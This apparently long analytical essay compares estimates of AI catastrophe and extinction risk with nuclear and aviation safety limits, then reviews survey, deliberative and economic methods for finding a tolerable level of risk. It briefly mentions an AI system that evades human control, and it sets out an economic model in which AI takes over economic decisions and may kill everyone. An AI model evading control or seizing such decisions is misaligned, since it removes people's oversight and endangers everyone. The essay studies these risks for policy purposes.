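Khlaaf and Myers West credit Starr with noticing that individual and societal risk reflect different values, which often conflict. They conflict because most accidents kill only some of the people exposed. If everyone is equally likely to be among the victims, then:

individual risk = probability of the event × share of people killed

Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. A 2% chance of human extinction gives each person a 2% chance of dying in it. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it is a tenth of the probability that it happens.

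The superforecasters' 43.4 million expected deaths amount to a 0.54% risk for each of 8 billion people by 2100, or about 7 in 100,000 a year. That is below the UK's upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Noetel presents this risk as about 4,000 times too high, but it would fall in the region that HSE calls tolerable if only individual risk counted. The risk based on the AI experts' numbers would be about five times the limit.

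But HSE set the UK limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to protect the few people most exposed to a particular plant, not for a hazard that covers the planet. Nearly everyone else faces a far smaller risk from the plant. If all 8 billion people faced a risk at the limit, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, over 5,000 times the 150 for aviation. By Noetel's method, then, the UK limit would be too high by the aviation standard. Partly for this reason, regulators have separate criteria for accidents with many victims. On ONR's criterion for accidents with 100 or more deaths, even the superforecasters' 2% is 27 times too high.

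### Extending the 50-death rule to 8 billion

ONR's criterion treats 100 deaths and 8 billion deaths alike, which seems far too lenient for an extinction. An obvious repair is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths. Extending HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year, along such a line gives:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year

A 2% risk of extinction by 2100 exceeds this by a factor of about 220 million, and a 0.01% risk by a factor of about a million.

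The answer depends heavily on where the line starts and how steeply it falls. Starting from ONR's upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths gives 1 in 8 trillion a year. Returning to HSE's criterion but raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, as the American advisory committee proposed, gives 1 in 35 trillion.

A stricter version appears in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It starts from British rules for nuclear waste, under which the National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it fell below 1 in a million a year for the most exposed group, which might contain only a few people. The paper treats this as a limit on the risk of killing about five people and concludes that the risk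 of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. This assumes the five would all die together, but the board's figure was for the risk to each person.

None of these results should be used as a limit for AI. HSE warned that its Canvey Island criterion might not suit even a burst dam, and extending it this far multiplies the deaths by 160 million. Nobody at HSE or in Parliament considered accidents anywhere near that size. Nor could anyone show that a technology met a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. An event that rare would be expected once in nearly 60 times the age of the universe, and the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far higher.

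The line may also be too lenient. It counts an extinction as 160 million accidents with 50 deaths each, so it gives no weight to the generations who would never be born. The exercise does support the weaker claim that a society which worries more about larger accidents should want a much lower limit for extinction than for 50 deaths. The existing criteria don't settle how much lower, which is a question of values.

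### Calculated risks and expert judgements

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by counting past failures. They combine the failure rates of many parts in a model of how an accident could develop. The result can be wrong, but other engineers can inspect each number and step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes bringing this kind of analysis to AI. It argues that current assessments rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and often make no serious attempt to cover the ways a system could cause harm.

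Until such models exist, the AI estimates in this comparison are mainly opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its probabilities as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and says that small changes in the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line. Neil Thompson, one of its co-authors, nevertheless said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. Those industries surely would if their own engineers had calculated a 10% risk. It is less clear how a nuclear regulator would respond to a 10% estimate based on specialists' impressions, though it would be unlikely to ignore it.

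The researchers also warn against combining such estimates as if the risks were independent, since the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Treating the 18 risks rated at 10% or more as independent would give at least an 85% chance of catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Aircraft designers can add the probabilities of their failure conditions because they define the conditions for that purpose.

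Most of the limits that AI developers set for themselves can't be included in this comparison. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", which developers use for help with biological weapons, is not quantified, so it can't be converted into deaths per year.

Publishing a numerical limit could also make the estimates worse. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company required to stay below 1 in 10,000 has a reason to produce an estimate of 1 in 20,000. Nuclear operators have the same incentive, but it is harder for them to base a low estimate on judgement that no outsider can check.

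### What counts as one plant?

Nuclear limits apply to a site or a reactor, and the FAA's applies to one failure condition in one type of aircraft. Forecasts about AI usually cover every system in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked survey respondents for the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths, the same toll as in HSE's criterion, or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

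The experts' figure averages about 4% a year, which is 200 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. But 200 industrial sites that each just met the limit would together carry the same 4% risk. Whether AI meets the limit therefore depends on whether the world's AI systems count as one site or several hundred. The survey question also covers purely financial disasters, which HSE's criterion does not cover.

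The choice matters even more for extinction. If ten AI developers were each allowed to impose a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction a year, all ten risks would fall on the same 8 billion people, for a total of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 7% by 2100. Ten nuclear plants in different counties, each held to the same limit, would expose almost nobody to a risk above it, because hardly anyone lives near more than one. A limit on extinction risk would therefore have to cover the whole AI industry, and somebody would have to divide it among the developers.

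Axios blurred this distinction when it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe". If that means one crash somewhere in the fleet, the risk is close to the 9% chance that the FAA's guidance allows for a single failure condition over the life of 1,000 aircraft. Passengers can accept this risk because each of them takes only a tiny share of the flights and is very unlikely to be on the one that crashes, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

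### Benefits and second chances

A nuclear plant supplies electricity, which coal or wind could also supply. Advanced AI might cure diseases or greatly speed up economic growth, and some people would accept more risk for that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) centers on what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. British and American regulators set their nuclear limits with the benefits of ordinary industries in mind, so those limits don't show how much risk people would accept for the benefits AI might bring.

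This objection is strongest against the lower boundaries, where regulators weigh cost against safety. It is weaker against the UK's upper limit, which HSE based on fairness and normally applies whatever the benefits. The fairness argument also applies well to AI, since someone in a village without reliable electricity would face the full risk of extinction but perhaps see very little of the growth.

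ALARP is hard to apply as well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that in an ordinary risk assessment the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible probability would rule out releasing a system. It suggests that ALARP eases the problem, but if the loss is infinite, so is the gain from any reduction in its probability, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate to that gain. ALARP works only after somebody has given extinction a finite value. If we count only 8 billion lives, a measure that cuts the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which would justify spending a great deal on it, but not an unlimited amount.

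Aviation and nuclear power could also learn from disasters. Investigators study a crash, regulators change the rules, and later aircraft are safer. Regulators can also check a limit against decades of flying. Nobody can test a limit on extinction risk that way, because a single failure would leave no one to revise it. A long run without failures isn't much comfort either. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that when a danger has not yet caused a catastrophe, this is "no guarantee that it will not the next time", unless people completely understand the danger.

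People could still learn from smaller accidents. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, AI would partly resemble aviation. But this depends on the small accidents having the same causes as the large one, and studying a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice may be of little help in stopping a system that evades human control.

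### Do the estimates still exceed the limits?

Someone who accepts all these objections can still reply that the estimates are so high that the details hardly matter. The fairest way to test this reply is to use the most lenient limit in the conversion table, the UK's upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year for one person. In each range below, the first figure is for a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity and the second is for one that kills everyone.

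| Estimate | Each person's risk per year, in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% extinction by 2100 | 0.5 |
| 2026 experts, 2% catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| 2026 experts, 10% catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid | 1.4 to 14 |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% extinction by 2100 | 4.1 |
| Metaculus, about 3% extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.1 |
| Hubinger, over 10% extinction within a decade | over 105 |

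In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, which attributes about three percentage points of that to AI.

Most of these estimates exceed the limit, so the reply is largely right about experts, but it is wrong about the superforecasters. If the public's tolerance resembles the UK limit, Noetel overstates the case in writing that even the lowest estimates are far above what the public will tolerate. All of the estimates are, however, well above the "broadly acceptable" boundary, which is 0.01 on this scale. Even on the superforecasters' figure, developers under the UK framework would have a duty to keep reducing the risk.

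Half of the Australian sample refused the 1% gamble. If the 1% meant the chance of extinction by 2100, it would be about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, which is close to the UK limit. The match may be a coincidence, because the same sample's answer about aviation converts to a limit at least 11 times stricter, or about 7,000 times stricter if it refers to an average person's flying.

A comparison is more reliable when the estimate is far above the limit. Hubinger's estimate would have to be more than 100 times too high for the actual risk to meet the UK limit. The 3% estimates would only have to be about four times too high, which is a small error for a judgement about something that has never happened.

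## Do other ways of asking give better answers?

If experts' estimates are only a few times higher than the public's limit, a survey has to measure that limit quite precisely. A tolerability scale can't do this if changing the number format or adding a line about lightning moves the answers by more than this gap. Researchers have tried several other ways to find out how much risk people will accept, and each avoids some of the scale's problems but adds others.

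| Method | What people do | Problem it avoids | Problem it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Live as usual, while researchers study the risks they take | Answers made up on the spot | People may not know the risk or have an alternative |
| Ratio ratings | Say how many times safer something should be | Tiny probabilities | The answer depends on how risky they think it is now |
| Trade-off questions | Choose between described options | Having to name or label a limit | The answer depends on what the description leaves out |
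| Deliberation | Learn and discuss before answering | Snap judgements | Speakers and materials can sway the group |
| Economic calculation | Nothing | Effects of the questionnaire | The economist's assumptions can decide the result |

### Inferring limits from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from what people already do, an approach known as revealed preference. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits in dollars. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so they would put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed willing to run voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

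A ratio like that would make it easy to set a limit on AI risk. A regulator could divide the risk of a dangerous hobby by 1,000, and the limit would be based on people's real choices instead of their answers to a questionnaire.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, checked the ratio by fitting new curves to Starr's data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. Because their slopes differ so much, the curves cross, and the ratio between them depends on the size of the benefit. Otway and Cohen called any single ratio speculative.

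They didn't put much faith in their own curves either, because they had so few data points. Starr's involuntary group had only four: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call flying voluntary. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The benefit of electricity was uncertain by a factor of ten. Starr put it at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without electricity, while an estimate based on the industry's sales was $100 at most.

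Starr also used miners' wages, which seemed to rise with the danger of the work. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, the third-power relationship became almost a straight line. Economists still infer the value of safety from wages. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, American workers who face a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death earn about $61 more on average, which implies a value of $6.1 million per life.

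None of this transfers well to an AI catastrophe, because nobody can opt out of one. Using chatbots every day doesn't show that a person accepts the risk, or what they would choose for everybody, because one person giving them up would reduce the risk by practically nothing.

Behaviour also depends on how large people think a risk is, and accident statistics don't record that. Starr seems to have recognised this problem, since Khlaaf and Myers West say he thought the acceptance of risk was inseparable from how people perceive it.

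### Asking how many times safer

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and co-authors asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, commercial aviation and power mowers. Participants rated risks or benefits by giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the safest one.

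Participants then said whether each activity was already safe enough, could be some number of times riskier, or needed to be some number of times safer. Fischhoff and co-authors explained that the acceptable level of risk was the point at which more safety would no longer be worth the drawbacks of achieving it, rather than the ideal level.

Participants thought most of the current risks were too high. This undermines revealed preference, which treats the risks of established activities as accepted by society. There was also little relationship between how risky and how beneficial participants thought the activities currently were. But when they set acceptable levels of risk, they allowed more risk for greater benefits. Starr may therefore have been right that people want risk to match benefit, even if he was wrong to infer this from existing risks.

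A later article by the same research group, *Rating the Risks*, compared the League members with students, members of a business club and risk experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, club members ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it 20th. All four groups ranked commercial aviation between 16th and 18th.

The great advantage of ratios is that people don't have to deal with tiny probabilities. Someone who has no idea whether 1 in 10,000 is a high risk for a power station may feel strongly that power stations should be ten times safer. But a regulator who wants a limit has to divide some starting risk by that ratio, and the respondent may have had a very different starting risk in mind. If AI should be 100 times safer, the limit is 1 in 1,000 for someone who starts from a 10% risk of extinction and about 1 in 26,000 for someone who starts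 from the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Starting points differed widely for nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official safety study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Someone who wanted to cut the death toll of such a year from 10,000 to 1,000 would ask for a tenfold improvement, but by the official figures about a threefold improvement would have been enough.

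People may not mean "less likely to kill" when they say "safer", either. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year, but the public's followed it only moderately. To predict the League members' and students' ratings well, the researchers also had to account for how much people dreaded each hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a disastrous year. A reliable off switch might make AI feel ten times safer to these people even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by only a third.

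People also misjudge ratios between familiar risks. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people generally knew which causes of death were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide was about as common as fatal stroke, when stroke was 11 times more common. In a follow-up, people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right only 90% of the time. Someone who wants AI to be "a million times safer" may likewise just mean "much safer".

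### Finding a limit through choices

Trade-off questions, such as the Australian SARA survey's question about accepting a ten-year delay in return for a lower risk, describe both sides of a decision. A single question shows only whether a person's limit is above or below the stated risk. A series of questions can narrow the limit down by raising or lowering the stated risk after each answer.

Suppose developers can release an advanced AI system now, with a stated chance that it kills everyone by 2100, or wait ten years, after which the same system will carry no such risk. The survey starts at 1 in 100,000, which is halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1 billion on a logarithmic scale. If the respondent would release the system, the next question states a higher risk. If the respondent would wait, it states a lower one. Here are the answers of an invented respondent, Maria:

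| Risk of releasing now | Maria's choice | Where her limit must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Release | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wait | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wait | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Three choices have narrowed the range from eight orders of magnitude to one, without Maria having to name a number or decide what "tolerable" means. Her limit applies only to a ten-year delay, but she can repeat the exercise with a one-year delay. She will presumably wait to avoid even smaller risks this time only if the length of the delay held her back before, so comparing the two limits shows how much the delay matters to her. People in Hammitt and Graham's car-safety survey responded more sensibly when the price stayed fixed and the risk varied, which gives some reason for optimism about this method.

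But if Maria misreads the first question and chooses to wait, the survey will test only risks below 1 in 100,000 and never find her real limit. The first risk shown may also anchor people's later answers. Researchers can start different people at different risks and repeat a question at the end. They can also include a risk-free release to identify people who want a delay whatever the risk.

A choice experiment varies several features at once. One option might combine a 5% risk with no delay, and another a 0.5% risk with a ten-year delay. Each respondent chooses between several such pairs, and a statistical model estimates how much weight people give to each feature. A simple version with invented weights is:

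value = −0.1 × years of delay − 0.4 × risk in percentage points

The immediate release has a value of −0.4 × 5 = −2.0. The delayed release has a value of −0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −1.2, which is 0.8 higher. In the standard model, the share of people who choose the delay is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. With these weights, removing one percentage point of risk is worth four years of waiting, because 0.4 is four times 0.1.

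That exchange rate has strange implications for small risks. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million removes about 0.01 percentage points, so the model predicts that people would wait only two weeks for it. That is correct if they care about expected deaths, but if they think in factors of ten, they might wait for years. A choice experiment that only includes risks between 0.5% and 5% can't tell which is true, yet an analyst could easily use its results to calculate a limit of 1 in a million.

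Describing the options in detail can also mislead people, because they tend to forget whatever the description omits. Slovic and colleagues recount an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group's diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. That group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but it assigned only twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics did almost as badly.

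Similarly, people asked whether they would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for cures for disease may forget about unemployment if the question doesn't mention it, even though they would have thought of it if asked simply about AI.

### When people refuse to trade

Some people won't make the trade at any price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. In experiments published in 2000, Tetlock and co-authors had people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's life-saving operation or save the hospital a million dollars. Readers thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who then saved the child. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long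 time.

People can find it offensive merely to consider certain trades. A survey that asks how much extinction risk they would accept for faster economic growth may provoke the same reaction. If they refuse every trade in a series of choices, the survey records their limit as below 1 in 1 billion, the bottom of the range. This would be a mistake, because they have rejected the question rather than given a very strict answer to it.

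Researchers could offer one group economic growth and another group life-saving medical advances, each with the same risk of catastrophe. If far fewer people refused the medical advances, many of the refusals in the first group were probably objections to trading lives for money. If just as many refused, the people refusing may object to any gamble with human survival.

One argument against taking absolute refusals at face value is that delay can also cause deaths. If advanced AI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, waiting ten years to remove a tiny risk of extinction means ten million deaths. People who refuse to compare the two are still choosing between them. But a refusal can also be a reasonable view about who gets to decide. A person might accept a 1 in a million risk after a worldwide vote and reject the same risk when a company imposes it. A follow-up question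 about who makes the decision would help separate this view from a refusal to accept any risk at all.

### Letting people name the benefits themselves

A survey can ask people to name the benefits themselves instead of giving them a list. The German survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* did this in June 2025. Its 488 respondents read about a tenant and a landlord in a dispute who both ask an AI for legal advice and then go before an AI mediator instead of a judge. Respondents wrote down the risks and benefits they saw in each use, then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

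Participants named 17 kinds of risk in AI legal advice and only eight kinds of benefit. Yet their average rating was 3.29 out of 5, slightly favoring the benefits. Counting their concerns alone would have suggested a more negative result.

The average for AI mediation was almost identical, at 3.28, although European law treats this use as high-risk and the other as less risky. Respondents may have seen little difference between the two uses in a dispute over rent, or they may have repeated their earlier answer. The ratings could also be a little too favourable, because people tend to agree with survey statements and this survey asked whether they agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks. Giving half of them the opposite statement would have shown how much this tendency affected the ratings.

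The written explanations are more useful than the ratings. Several people would accept AI advice only if a lawyer checked it, and others wanted judges to keep the final decision in court. One respondent wrote that "with clear rules, risks can be controlled effectively". This is close to HSE's idea of tolerating a risk, which depends on confidence that somebody is controlling it. Someone who ticks "tolerable" on a four-label scale can't state such conditions.

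However, writing explanations takes effort, and 259 of the 858 people who began the survey didn't finish. The sample may therefore contain too many people who enjoy writing about AI. Quotas for age, gender and education wouldn't fix this, because those traits, together with political position, experience with AI and views on fairness, explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

The survey also didn't mention any probabilities, so it can't provide a numerical limit. A similar survey about catastrophe could ask people to write down what they hope for and fear from AI, then give them a series of choices like Maria's. Their notes would help explain their choices, and writing them might make people less likely to forget what the questions left out.

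### Giving people time to learn and discuss

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give people much more time to think. Organisers choose participants at random, give them balanced reading material, and let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, often over several days. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questions before and after this process. People who start with no opinion about small probabilities have a chance to form one before they give a final answer.

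No assembly or deliberative poll in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much risk of AI catastrophe its participants would accept, so it is unknown how far deliberation would move people's limits or whether the changes would last. The closest precedents come from nuclear power. At the Hinkley Point inquiry, a barrister rather than a random group of citizens set a number for the tolerable risk of large accidents, after lengthy public hearings.

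*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some idea of how a single evening can affect people's views. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then challenged him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Around 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

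Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the researchers used the midpoints. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer at all:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
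|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

People new to the topic changed their estimates the most, and they became much more confident in their answers. Familiarity with the topic had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher ones. Most of the public is probably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so one persuasive speaker could noticeably change the result of a citizens' assembly.

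The newcomers may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have just followed the speaker. We can't tell which from this event, because no comparison group heard a sceptic. Soares and Kestin also ran the event themselves and wrote the study. They acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title and may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after it. They report no later survey, so the change may have faded within a week.

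The questions were also about what people believed, so the study can't show whether anyone changed how much risk they would accept. A deliberative poll about tolerance would have to ask about that separately.

Even a balanced discussion might make people more worried. Slovic and colleagues warn that talking about an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely, whatever the evidence. They give the example of scientists who drew attention to hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as public debate turned to ever more frightening scenarios. To check for this effect, organisers could also survey a group that reads the same material without discussing it, then survey both groups again six months later.

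### Calculating what a planner would accept

Economists can avoid questionnaires by calculating the risk that an ideal decision-maker would accept on humanity's behalf. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, this "social planner" compares two futures. In one, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the main economic decisions and then either kills everyone immediately, with probability p, or makes consumption grow much faster, for example by 30% a year.

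If W₀ is the total welfare of the first future and W₁ is the welfare of the second when it goes well, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) × W₁. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The planner would accept a risk of up to 50% if fast growth would make the future twice as good, but only up to about 1% if it would make the future 1% better. The acceptable risk therefore depends almost entirely on how much extra consumption improves people's lives.

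The number θ, called risk aversion, represents this in the model. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare has a ceiling. People already near that ceiling could lose everything, but have little to gain from even spectacular growth.

The second column of the table gives the published limits for 30% growth, with future welfare discounted by 3% a year. The third column gives the results of the same equations with one change to the starting point.

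| Risk aversion (θ) | Published limit | Limit if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

(The text of the paper once gives the 0.28% as "0.0028%", which is a slip.)

The published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could just stay alive on one dollar. This puts them very close to the ceiling when θ is above 1. If the ratio is 100 instead, growth can still add more, and the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to 6.2%. AI experts in the forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction at 3%, which is ten times the first limit and half the second, so an assumption about subsistence that few readers would notice can reverse the planner's decision.

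Surprisingly, a more patient planner accepts more risk when θ is 1. A planner who discounts the future by only 0.2% a year accepts a risk of up to 88%, compared with 45% at a discount rate of 3%. The patient planner cares more about the distant future, which in this model is extremely rich if humanity survives the takeover.

The model also covers an AI that makes everyone rich but is certain to kill them later. With 3% discounting, 30% growth and θ = 1, the planner accepts this if extinction comes at least 42 years after the takeover. At θ = 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years. Many people would find it monstrous to agree to certain extinction in 42 years, which is a good reason to doubt that the model describes their values.

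*The Economics of p(doom)* favours values of θ above 1 because most estimates from people's economic behaviour fall there. So the calculation still relies on revealed preference, inferring people's attitude to extinction from how they handle money. The paper itself urges caution about this step.

The method would need to measure θ very precisely. Suppose a coin toss will either double a person's income for life or cut it. Someone with θ = 1 would accept the toss if the cut was at most a half, and someone with θ = 2 if it was at most a third. These two people seem similar, and a survey could easily confuse them. But in the published results, their limits on extinction risk are 45% and 0.001%, which differ by a factor of about 40,000. Asking people about survival directly, as Maria's questions do, at least avoids magnifying small errors like this.
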